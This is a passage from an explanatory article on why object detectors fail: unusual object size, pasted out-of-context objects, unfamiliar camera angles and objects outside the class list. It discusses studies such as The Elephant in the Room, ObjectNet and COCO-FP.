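Ignoring size keeps the toothbrush but leaves the keyboard at 0.50. A factor of 1/1,000 removes both, however clear the toothbrush's bristles are. The best setting depends on how common giant objects are. A strong penalty rarely causes errors in a bathroom, which almost never contains one, but it could remove many real objects from a shop window full of oversized display models.

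Eckstein and colleagues expect people to gain more from this strategy than detectors would. Human vision is sharp only near the point of gaze, so people can easily confuse a blurred shape at the edge of view with the target. A detector processes the whole image at the same resolution, so it does not have this problem.

To copy the strategy, a detector would have to allow for distance, because a phone held close to the lens can cover more pixels than a keyboard across the room. People make this adjustment early in visual processing. *Scenes Modulate Object Processing Before Interacting With Memory Templates* (Gayet and Peelen, 2019) tested 71 participants with the Ponzo illusion, in which the background makes one of two shapes look larger although both are the same size on the retina. Shapes drew more attention when their apparent size matched the object that people were looking for. *The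 transverse occipital sulcus and intraparietal sulcus show neural selectivity to object-scene size relationships* (Welbourne, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2021), a brain-scanning study from Eckstein's group, linked sensitivity to an object's size relative to its scene with regions involved in processing scenes and directing attention. *Context in object detection* suggests that detectors could use depth estimates to allow for distance.

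### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an object out of one COCO photograph along the annotators' outline, pasted it into another photograph, and ran a detector on the result. Then they moved the object a few pixels and repeated the test until they had covered the whole image. They used five detectors trained on COCO, and every pasted object belonged to one of COCO's classes.

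The best-known example is a photograph of a man playing a video game in a living room. A version of Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 43, the strongest of the five detectors, correctly labelled the furniture and other objects in the original. After the researchers added an elephant, the detector missed it in many positions and labelled it "chair" in one. It also relabelled a real chair as "couch" and stopped detecting a cup and some books. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* reports that such errors occurred even when the elephant was far from the affected objects.

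Randomly chosen pairs of photographs produced similar errors. When Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs, the same detector found the keyboard with high confidence, but labelled a partly covered hot dog "sandwich" and "doughnut". With the keyboard in another position, it labelled a hot dog "teddy bear". The researchers sorted these test images by how many new classes appeared in the output, so the printed examples are the most striking ones.

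To find out how common the effect was, they tested 29 images with the pasted object at positions five pixels apart. For each position they matched the new boxes with the original boxes of the same class and calculated

match score = sum of the overlaps of matched boxes / number of boxes

where each overlap is an IoU. The number of boxes is the larger of the two counts, before and after pasting, with one box subtracted from the new count to allow for the pasted object itself. A score of 1 means that nothing else in the picture changed. The table gives the share of positions with a score below three cut-offs.

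| Positions included | Below 0.5 | Below 0.7 | Below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no original box | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% |

Most of the disruption came from the pasted object covering other things, which would also make them harder for a person to see. The last row is surprising because the pasted object there didn't touch anything the detector had found.

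If a scene has five original boxes and one disappears while the others stay exactly where they were, the match score is 4/5, or 0.8. The cut-offs for the first two columns are too low to count this loss. The last column counts it, but also counts images in which the borders of the boxes only shifted slightly. In scenes with fewer than 20 boxes, losing or relabelling even one object brings the score below 0.95, so the figure of 9% is roughly an upper limit on how often an uncovered object disappeared or changed class.

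### How a pasted object can affect a distant one

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes and think the main one is interference between features. The features in a box depend on the background inside it and also on pixels outside it, because each layer of the network combines information from a wider area than the one before. A new object can therefore change the numbers that the detector uses to classify its neighbours.

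In one experiment, YOLOv3, a one-stage detector from 2018, labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside its bounding box did not change the label. Also blacking out the background inside the box, which left only the cat's pixels, changed the label to "cat". Then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed it to "dog". The cat's pixels were the same throughout, so both the background within the box and the area beyond it could change the label.

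Another possible cause is non-maximum suppression, the procedure that deletes duplicate boxes. In a crowded row of chairs, a detector might produce three boxes, A, B and C, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. B overlaps heavily with both A and C, but A and C barely overlap. Normally the procedure keeps A, deletes B and keeps C. If an elephant hides the chair in A, that box disappears, so the procedure keeps B and deletes C. The chair in C then has no box, even though the elephant doesn't cover it. This explanation cannot apply to YOLO26 in its default form or to transformer detectors that skip the procedure.

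Unlikely combinations of objects may also contribute to errors, since COCO's training photographs may contain no elephant beside a bookshelf. To test this, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to new positions within the same photograph, so that no new category entered the scene. The detector still made errors, so rare pairs of categories are not necessary for the effect. It labelled a cow's foot "remote" when it was near a television, and a partly covered plant "handbag" or "cup" when it was near someone's hand. These mistakes suggest that the detector had learned which objects usually appear near televisions and hands.

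John Tsotsos told Quanta Magazine that in the last layers of such a network "you have everything connected to everything". He contrasted this with human vision, which can go back for a second look when the first is confusing. Most detectors process an image in only one direction.

### Whether the pasted edges are to blame

Pasting an object into a photo leaves a sharp outline, and its lighting rarely matches the room's. A detector might react to these flaws rather than to the elephant itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that such edges may be unlike anything in the training images, and their experiment does not rule out this explanation.

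A better test pastes the same kinds of objects into both suitable and unsuitable scenes, because the flaws are then present in both. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) introduced such a collection. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, used it to compare people with several networks, including a Faster R-CNN that received the correct box and only had to name the object inside. The percentages of correct names for the smallest and largest objects were:

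| | Original photograph | Pasted into a suitable scene | Pasted into an unsuitable scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, smallest | 24.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, largest | 71.5 | 64.3 | 55.0 |
| People, smallest | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| People, largest | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 |

For the largest objects, pasting alone lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and an unsuitable scene lowered it by another 9. For the smallest, the drops were 14 points from pasting and 5 from the unsuitable scene. The objection is therefore partly right, because pasting does harm recognition, through unnatural edges or errors in size and position, but the scene also has its own effect. In most of these comparisons, people's accuracy fell even more than the detector's, so people depend on context too.

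Bomatter and colleagues avoided pasting by generating 15,773 images of household scenes in 3D software, which leaves no cut edges. In some images, an object floated in the air or stood in the wrong room, and in 5,858 an object was two, three or four times its normal size. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and typed a word for the marked object. They were less accurate when the object was too large, as in Eckstein's experiment, where people searched for an object instead of naming it.

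Bomatter and colleagues also built a network, CRTNet, that processes an object and its surroundings separately and then combines the results. Its accuracy fell too when the object was the wrong size. So a network can use information about size, and one that does can make the same kind of mistake as a person.

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, also rely on the scene when naming objects, and confirmed this on photographs that had not been digitally altered. For future tests, *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) provides 97,722 COCO images in which an image generator has replaced one object with another. This should give smoother edges than cutting and pasting, though generated objects can have other flaws.

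### Why surroundings matter more than size

The two experiments disturbed different kinds of context. Eckstein's giant toothbrush lay by a bathroom sink, so its surroundings were typical for a toothbrush. Rosenfeld's elephant stood in a living room, among objects that rarely appear near elephants. Eckstein and colleagues recorded only the score of the enlarged object, while Rosenfeld and colleagues counted changes to everything else.

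A detector can learn to use an object's surroundings without any special mechanism. If toothbrushes in the training photographs often appear near taps and tiles, features of the taps and tiles help to predict the label "toothbrush", and training strengthens that link. The network does not need to recognise the room as a bathroom. It can then mistake a similar shape near a tap for a toothbrush.

To use relative size, the detector would have to identify the sink, compare its size with the toothbrush's, and allow for any difference in distance. Faster R-CNN classifies each candidate box separately, so it never explicitly compares one box with another. Transformer detectors, which relate distant parts of an image, could in principle compare the sink and the toothbrush. But as with toy cars, training would do little to encourage this comparison if it prevented few mistakes on the training photographs.

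This account explains both results, but neither experiment tested it directly. More recent evidence from vision-language models fits it. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1 on images that contradict common sense. Most did relatively well when an object clashed with its scene and consistently worse when the object's size or proportions were wrong, especially the models with freely available weights. The models had to describe the oddity, which is harder than drawing a box around an object.

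Training images with deliberate size errors could provide the missing reward for noticing that an object is the wrong size. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) describes a dataset made from COCO in which some objects are two to five times their original size. The dataset is meant to train programs to flag objects that do not belong, rather than name them.

Making a detector ignore context entirely would be a mistake, because context helps most when an object is too small to identify alone. A distant bicycle that covers a few pixels may be recognisable only because it is on a road. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, people named the smallest objects correctly 4.7 times as often when they saw the whole image as when they saw only the box around the object, and a network built to use context did so 2.5 times as often. For the largest objects, the ratios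 were only 1.1 for people and 1.05 for the network.

### Tests on newer detectors

A search found no published repeat of the giant-object test on detectors from 2024 to 2026. Repeating it would take little work, because the images, the students' answers and the detectors' scores are public in *Data from "Humans but not Deep Neural Networks Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes"* (Eckstein, 2017). The images include the control version that could separate the effect of wrong size from the effect of extra pixels.

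Researchers have studied surroundings more. *ObjectCompose* (2024) used an image generator to replace the background of real photographs while preserving the main object. Detectors performed reasonably well on the edited images, and better than image classifiers. The paper attributes this to detectors using the relation between object and background during training.

The closest recent counterpart to the elephant experiment is *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that changes the relation between an object and its surroundings but not the object's identity. It covers Faster R-CNN, a version of YOLO26, and three transformer detectors: Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE. It also distinguishes between detectors that fail to form a candidate box and those that form one but give it a lower score. Lowering the score threshold can recover a low-scoring box, but not one that was never formed.

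Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) used unaltered photographs for another test, *ORIC*. They selected 1,000 questions about COCO objects that were present but unexpected, and 1,000 about objects that were absent but would have suited the scene. To find unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 a list of the larger things in a photograph, without the image, and asked whether a smaller object was likely to be there too. They kept the objects for which it answered "no".

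They then ran two open-vocabulary detectors and counted any box with a score of at least 0.25 as a "yes". Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro found 91.7% of the unexpected objects but also reported 44.9% of the absent objects. OWLv2's figures were 63.1% and 18.6%. The two detectors seem to make opposite errors, but much of the difference may come from applying the same threshold to models whose scores aren't comparable.

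Missing labels explain little of this, since a manual check of 300 questions found errors in only 2%. However, the main comparison has no matching set of ordinary questions for the detectors, so it does not show how much of their error comes from the mismatch with the scene. As a rough comparison, GPT-5 found 94.3% of large objects in POPE, the older test based on COCO, and 84.3% of those in ORIC.

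### Adding people's expectations to a detector's score

Developers can combine a detector's score with separate information about the scene instead of retraining the detector. Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, tried this with 11 volunteers and 650 photographs that contained no cars or people. The volunteers rated how likely a car or a person was to appear in each scene, and drew a box to show where they would expect it and at what size. Their answers largely agreed. For car size, the correlation between the average answers of two halves of the group was 0.89.

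Katti and colleagues trained a simple model to predict these answers from the coarse layout of a scene. For new photographs, they gave the predictions and a network's confidence score to a classifier, which decided whether the scene contained a car or a person. Accuracy with Faster R-CNN changed as follows:

| Information added to the score | Cars (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 80.6 |
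| Expected size | 83.2 | 80.6 |
| Expected height in the image | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Likelihood of the object | 85.0 | 80.6 |
| All expectations for cars and people | 86.2 | 82.0 |

These results come from scenes similar to those the volunteers had rated. Across all scenes, the gain was only about 1%. Expected size alone added 0.8 points for cars and nothing for people, but this experiment did not test the size check that would reject the keyboard. The classifier received the size people would expect in the scene but not the size of the object the network had found, so it could not compare the two. It also gave one answer per scene instead of judging each box.

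The gains were sometimes larger for other objects. Adding the expectations for cars and people raised Faster R-CNN's accuracy for dogs from 43.6% to 63.8%, although only 53 of the scenes contained dogs. Accuracy for bottles, chairs and trains did not change. Both networks in the study are now old, and a current detector might gain less, since Katti and colleagues found that the categories with the lowest accuracy tended to improve most.

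One method accepts weaker evidence for an object that is likely in the scene and requires stronger evidence for one that is unlikely. Suppose it reports a car when score + 0.3 × likelihood is at least 0.7. A distant car on a motorway, with a score of 0.5 and a likelihood of 0.9, reaches 0.77, so the method reports it. A box-shaped bar counter, with a score of 0.65 and a likelihood of 0.1, reaches only 0.68, so the method correctly rejects it. But it also rejects a real car on display in a hotel lobby that has the same score and likelihood as the bar counter.

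## A target recogniser moved to a new camera angle

A familiar object can become hard to recognise when only the camera's position changes. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that had worked well under ideal conditions. Its data first came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from above and to one side. The program then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%.

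### What the account supports

Everything public about the test comes from these remarks, and a search found no technical report. Simpson probably made them at a military intelligence conference on Monday 6 December 2021. Defense One dates them only to a Monday, but DVIDS's *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks* (2021) shows him speaking at the conference that day.

Simpson did not say how many images the test used, how accurate the program was with the first sensor, or what counted as a correct answer. The 25% accuracy could mean that a quarter of the program's detections were correct, or that it found a quarter of the missiles. The 90% could be its average confidence score, or the share of its answers that scored above some threshold. If it was the average score, someone who trusted the scores would have expected 10 errors in 100 answers and got 75. Training does not require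 low scores for unfamiliar views, so the high confidence is not surprising.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though Defense One called this a "subtle tweak". It did not say whether either sensor was an ordinary camera. If one recorded heat or radar echoes, the new angle may explain only part of the failure. Simpson blamed the people who chose the training data, not the algorithm.

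Some retellings changed the story. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the missile to surface-to-air and the confidence to a "90% confidence interval", a statistical term for a range of plausible values. Fudzilla headlined its 2021 story *AI is rubbish at killing people*, although Simpson was talking about recognition. In 2026, Air Force Times described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described one experiment with one change of data, which doesn't give the accuracy for real conditions in general.

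### What disappears in a view from overhead

Suppose a missile launcher is roughly a box, 3 m wide and 3 m high, and a distant camera looks at its long side. The camera's angle below the horizontal determines how much of the image shows the side and how much shows the roof:

visible side = height × cos(angle)

visible roof = width × sin(angle)

| Camera angle below the horizontal | Visible side | Visible roof | Side's share of the vehicle in the image |
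|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.82 m | 1.03 m | 73% |
| 45° | 2.12 m | 2.12 m | 50% |
| 85° | 0.26 m | 2.99 m | 8% |

The wheels, cab doors and outline of the missile are visible at 20° but have almost vanished at 85°. An upright missile looks even more different as the angle changes. One that is 11 m tall and 0.9 m wide looks like a long column from the side and a small disc from directly above.

Training strengthens the features that help a detector separate the labels in its training images. If those images were taken at an oblique angle, the detector can separate the labels mostly by wheels and side outlines, so training does little to strengthen features of the roof.

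Developers often rotate training photographs at random. This can teach a detector to recognise a launcher pointing in any direction across an aerial image, but it cannot reveal a roof that the original photograph did not show. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research which found that networks trained on rotated images coped well with objects turned within the picture, but not with objects turned to expose another side.

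### A car recogniser that failed at the corners

A better documented failure comes from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. In *What Smart Sensors Can't See*, Berndt and Meyers trained small networks with Google's Visual Wake Words method. The method uses COCO photographs to train a network that can wake a cheap, low-power device when one kind of object comes into view. The network outputs only yes or no, which is a simpler task than a detector's because it doesn't have to draw boxes.

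Accuracy on held-out COCO images was high even for rare classes, and it passed 99% for apples. This surprised Berndt and Meyers, but rarity may partly explain it. If apples appear in 1% of the images, a program that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time.

Berndt and Meyers then took 199 photographs in a city with an inexpensive camera, 120 of them with a car fully in view. The car network was right about 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a program that always answers "yes". Reducing the images to 96 by 96 pixels in greyscale made little difference. But they had composed the pictures the way a photographer would, so the new test set had much the same viewpoints as COCO.

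Berndt and Meyers saw the problem when they walked around individual cars with the camera running. The network did very well from the side, but struggled from about 30 degrees off the centre of the front or rear, and when only the rear was visible. Networks for bicycles also did best from the side at adult eye height, and their accuracy fell noticeably when the camera was higher or closer to the front or rear. They confirmed the bicycle result with a separate set of photographs, but give no error rate for each angle.

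When a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is seen from 30 degrees off the front, its side looks 2.25 m long and its front 1.56 m wide, so both have different proportions than when seen straight on. Its wheels look half as wide as they are tall.

Berndt and Meyers suggest that the cause is how COCO's makers collected their images. The photographs come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where people post pictures they have composed, mostly from standing height. This is plausible, but they do not report how often COCO shows cars from each angle, so their explanation is untested. The same habit affects photographs of other objects. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large collection of 3D models, points out that few people would photograph a television from the floor behind it.

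Overall accuracy can be high despite such gaps because it is an average weighted by how often each view occurs in the test set. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on familiar angles, which make up 90% of the test photographs, and 45% accurate on unfamiliar angles, which make up the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. On images from a ceiling camera that captures only unfamiliar angles, its accuracy would be 45%.

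### Familiar objects in random poses

Walking around a car covers only one circle of viewpoints. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues used computer graphics to cover the rest. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and ten were street objects, such as a traffic light.

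The researchers tested Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To check that the 3D models looked realistic enough, they first showed it each one upright, at three distances and from 12 directions. The classifier was right on 83% of these views, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs.

They then gave each object random rotations, positions and distances against a plain background, under three levels of lighting. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of these images. The paper's claim that such networks misclassify 97% of an object's possible poses comes from this figure.

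That percentage depends on treating every pose as equally likely, so upside-down buses counted as much as upright ones, even though they are rarer on roads. The random distances also covered a range of 28 units, while the first check used distances of 4, 6 and 8, so more than two-thirds of the objects were farther away than in any check image. Some of the errors must have occurred because the objects appeared small, not because they were rotated.

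Alcorn and colleagues isolated rotation better in another test, which started from poses that the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time to random values. For the median object, turning it about its vertical axis, as if the viewer were walking around it, caused errors in 69% of cases, and tipping it forwards or backwards did so in 83%. The smallest rotations that produced an error were typically 8 to 10 degrees.

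To see whether a detector had the same weakness, they tested YOLOv3, trained on COCO, on poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a score of at least 0.9. The poses covered the 13 objects on both networks' class lists. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses. Every image in the test had already fooled another network, so this figure is not YOLOv3's error rate for random poses. It does show that the weakness is not limited to one network design or one set of training photographs. Two other ImageNet classifiers failed on more than 99% of the poses.

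### Household objects at deliberately odd angles

Tests with computer graphics don't show whether real photographs cause the same trouble. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues examined this in *ObjectNet* (2019), which introduced the collection of household objects mentioned earlier. An app told paid workers which object to photograph at home and assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to hold the object. The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 classes.

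Six ImageNet classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. In a small trial, people answered correctly about 95% of the time.

The researchers estimated the effect of each factor by comparing the best and worst settings within each class. The gap was about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for viewpoint and room. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best and worst settings after seeing the results. With about 55 photographs per class and viewpoint, and an accuracy near 29%, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points between the best and worst of three viewpoints.

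Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, also objected that Barbu and colleagues had called their classifiers "object detectors" but given them whole scenes that often contained several things. Borji drew boxes around the named objects in 18,574 photographs and ran classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photographs, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. He calculated that, even on generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet would remain. Clutter therefore explains a good part of the original drop, but not all of it. Miller and colleagues later tested real detectors, which also missed far more objects on ObjectNet than on COCO.

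Barbu and colleagues also retrained a classifier on some of the ObjectNet photographs and tested it on others. For the 113 classes that ImageNet shares, accuracy changed as follows:

| ObjectNet training photographs per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 (half the collection) | 50% |

MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* says that the models "improved only slightly". The 21-point rise was more than slight, but it was small for this kind of retraining. On 11 other collections, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. The researchers retrained only the network's last layer, which left the visual features from ImageNet unchanged. If those features do not capture the back of a chair well, a new last layer cannot add what is missing. The experiment provides little evidence about a network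 trained on unusual angles from the start.

### Results from newer models

All these tests used older networks, and later ones have improved. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet, a classifier trained partly on 300 million images, failed on 14.5% of random rotations. This figure is not directly comparable with the 97% for Inception-v3, because that test also varied distance and position, but the difference is large.

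Ollikka and colleagues then compared people with newer models, using 3D models of 51 objects. Each person or model saw an object and chose between two labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, image shown for 0.04 seconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Average of five image classifiers | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
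| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The researchers chose nearly half the rotated images because those images had fooled EfficientNet, so the test was harder than random rotations would have been. On the rest, the five classifiers averaged 80%. They were almost always right when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright, so the artificial look of the images was not the main problem.

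Gemini's result shows that a network can name objects at unusual angles about as well as people can, but the test doesn't show how it does so. Gemini may have been trained on more varied views, or it may have used the two offered labels to reconsider the image, as a person can.

Three studies from 2026 suggest that vision-language models still have trouble relating one view of an object to another. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, nine open-weight models correctly judged whether an object had rotated in 84.2% of cases on average. When asked whether the rotation passed 90 degrees, they averaged 37.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 93.3% for people. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* asked models whether one character was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised only 53% of the true matches in Times New Roman and 70% in a collection of handwritten characters. Models did much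 better with photographs than with sketches, which suggests that they rely on recognising the object. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* found that many models could read an image both before and after rotation, but could almost never predict the rotated result from the original.

None of these tasks involves drawing boxes, so they show only indirectly how a detector might handle a view missing from its training images. A model that cannot work out how a launcher seen from the side would look from above needs pictures from above, or of something similar enough.

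### Whether more data is the cure

EfficientNet's results support collecting more images to fix these failures, but which views the images show matters more than how many there are. SWAG, the best of the five classifiers that Ollikka and colleagues tested, was trained on 3.6 billion images from Instagram, and its accuracy still fell from 100% on upright objects to 70.1% on rotated ones. Another billion Instagram photographs would contain few televisions seen from behind, because people who post there choose flattering angles.

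Deliberate collection can fill such gaps, and for household objects it is fairly cheap. ObjectNet's 50 rotations, three viewpoints and four rooms make 600 combinations per class, or 187,800 for all 313 classes. Each photograph took a worker about a minute and a half, at about $10 an hour, and the researchers rejected 48% of the photographs. At those rates, collecting one usable photograph of every combination would cost about $90,000 in wages. Those photographs would still show only one of many different chairs in each position. Boris Katz, one of ObjectNet's creators, told MIT News that there are diminishing returns to more data, and that "you can't view an object from every angle and in every context".

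A company that installs a fixed camera can collect training images from that camera instead of covering every angle. The retraining results for ObjectNet suggest that even a few images per class help. Berndt and Meyers recommend carrying a camera around while the model runs to find the angles where it performs poorly before customers do.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former navy pilot whose work Defense One cites, attributes this kind of failure to training with too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but armed forces can't do the same for a foreign army's missiles. They may have plenty of images from satellites and drones but very few from other positions. Simpson's example fits this explanation only partly, since the program failed on the overhead view, which armed forces tend to have in quantity. The team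 may have had suitable images and not used them, or may have had few of that particular missile.

Developers can also build a 3D model of an object and render synthetic images of it from any angle. Alcorn and colleagues tried a version of this with AlexNet, an older classifier. When they added random poses of their 30 objects to its training images, its error rate on new poses of the same objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned what one particular fire truck looks like from every side, but this helped little with other fire trucks. The added images showed only one object per class, so they couldn't teach it how fire trucks differ, and Alcorn and colleagues accept that using many more 3D models might help. If engineers know a missile only from a few photographs, they would have to guess the shape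 of any sides the photographs don't show.

### Accuracy of military systems in use

Published figures for systems in service are scarce. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven, a US military system that analyses satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are second-hand and at least two years old, and the article does not specify which objects or images they cover. They also do not show how accurate Maven is from a new camera angle.

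Ordinary test images may also lack camouflaged targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is his estimate, not a measured rate.

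## Detectors shown objects that are not on their class list

Unlike the missile seen from above, an unknown object has no correct label on the recogniser's list, so a detector can only give it a wrong label or ignore it. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (Han, 2022) shows that a Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC, whose 20 classes include "horse" but not "zebra", labels a zebra "horse" with high confidence. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (Inkawhich, 2024) notes that a detector can ignore an unknown object because no candidate box covers it. The detector missed the distant bicycle in the street photograph for the same reason.

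Whether it is worse to mislabel an unlisted object or to ignore it depends on the use. Suppose a car's detector lists pedestrians and vehicles but no animals, and a horse is standing in the road. If the detector labels the horse "pedestrian", the car will probably brake, although it may wrongly predict how the horse will move. If the detector ignores the horse, the car may not brake. For other systems, the wrong label does more harm. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a detector that sets off fire extinguishers when it reports a fire, and so needs to ignore things that only look like fire.

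Mean average precision (mAP) does not penalise a detector for ignoring an unknown object, such as the rubbish bin, and it counts wrong labels on unknown objects together with all other false positives.

### The first tests

Dhamija, Gunther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, were the first to define this problem formally and propose a standard way of testing for it. They found that detectors often gave unknown objects a listed label with very high confidence, even though training had taught them to reject everything outside the list. They also introduced a metric, wilderness impact, which compares precision on photographs without and with unknown objects:

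wilderness impact = precision without unknown objects / precision with unknown objects − 1

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes on ordinary test photographs and 80 are correct, a precision of 0.80. Adding photographs of unknown objects produces 25 more boxes, all wrong, and precision falls to 80/125, or 0.64. The wilderness impact, which measures this fall, is 0.80/0.64 − 1 = 0.25. Researchers often report it with the absolute open-set error, the number of unknown objects that the detector gives a label from its class list. Here that error is 25 if each new box surrounds a different unknown object.

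A detector that ignores every unknown object gets a perfect score of 0 on both metrics. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) makes this point about the version of wilderness impact that most later papers used. Some newer systems can also label objects "unknown", and *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) adds that neither metric penalises them for giving that label to a real car.

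### Photographs chosen because a detector fails on them

*Natural Adversarial Objects* is a collection of 7,934 unaltered but misleading photographs with 9,943 labelled objects. To build it, its makers first ran EfficientDet-D7, a one-stage detector trained on COCO, on the roughly 1.9 million training photographs of Open Images. They looked for boxes with a score above 0.8 that matched either no labelled object or one with a different label, and found at least one such box in 43,860 photographs.

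Many of these boxes could have been correct, because Open Images labels only some of the objects in each photograph. Five annotators therefore checked each photograph. They also rejected objects that were blurred, partly hidden or badly boxed, which left 18.1% of the photographs. Other annotators then drew boxes around every object in the remaining photographs that belonged to one of COCO's 80 classes.

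In the remaining photographs, the detector labelled a shark "airplane", a coin "clock", a moth "umbrella" and a skull "donut". The shark's fin resembles an aircraft's tail, and coins and clocks are both round with characters near the rim. Some errors involve objects on the class list, such as a car labelled "motorcycle". The makers therefore calculated mAP twice, the second time without counting boxes on unknown objects as false positives.

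| Detector | mAP on COCO | mAP on Natural Adversarial Objects | The same, ignoring boxes on unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7 lost 40 points of mAP, a 74.5% drop. Ignoring its boxes on unknown objects restored 13 of those points, so about two-thirds of the drop had other causes, including errors on objects on its class list.

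The size of the fall also reflects how the makers chose the photographs. Suppose two detectors each make a confident error on 5 photographs in 100, but never on the same ones. If a collection contained only the first detector's errors, the first would be wrong on every photograph and the second on none. EfficientDet-D7's result therefore doesn't show how often it fails on ordinary photographs. The collection's share of the Open Images photographs, about 1 in 240, isn't an error rate either, because the annotators discarded real errors on blurred or partly hidden objects.

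The results for the other detectors are more informative, since their errors were not used to select the images. The four in the table lost between 60% and 72%, so detectors trained on COCO evidently share many of these errors. The paper also concludes that newer detectors are no more robust than older ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because EfficientDet-D7 was tested on images selected from its own mistakes. The smaller EfficientDet-D4 did better than D7 on this test, although it is worse on COCO.

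The paper also reports that Faster R-CNN's score fell by only 36.3%, from 21.2 to 13.5. The 21.2 is suspiciously low. Liu and colleagues measured 43.2 on COCO for a larger version of Faster R-CNN, so the 21.2 may come from a weaker version than the one that scored 13.5.

### Photographs with nothing to detect

Liu and colleagues built a test from photographs that contain no object on the detector's class list, so every box a detector draws is wrong. They took the photographs from ImageNet, where most pictures show one main object against a simple background. Such pictures should be easy to handle, but YOLOv9-E, a large one-stage detector trained on COCO, drew high-scoring boxes on many of them.

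The researchers removed ImageNet categories that overlap with COCO's classes, including doubtful cases such as compasses, which resemble clocks. About 600 categories remained. They ran Co-DETR, a transformer detector with an mAP of 64.1 on COCO, on 50 photographs from each and dropped the categories that produced few or no boxes. From the rest, they kept photographs on which Co-DETR drew a box with a score above 0.3, and checked by hand that no COCO object was present. Where Co-DETR confused several categories with the same class, they kept only the category with the most errors. For example, it labelled koalas, sea lions and dugongs "bear", so they kept only the dugongs.

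This gave 3,772 photographs in 50 categories. Adding them to COCO's 5,000 validation photographs makes COCO-FP, where FP stands for false positives. The added photographs contain no listed objects, so they can't change how many objects a detector finds. Any fall in mAP comes from false positives on these photographs. The paper reports the fall rather than the number of false positives. With an IoU requirement of 0.5, the results include:

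| Detector | COCO | COCO-FP | Fall |
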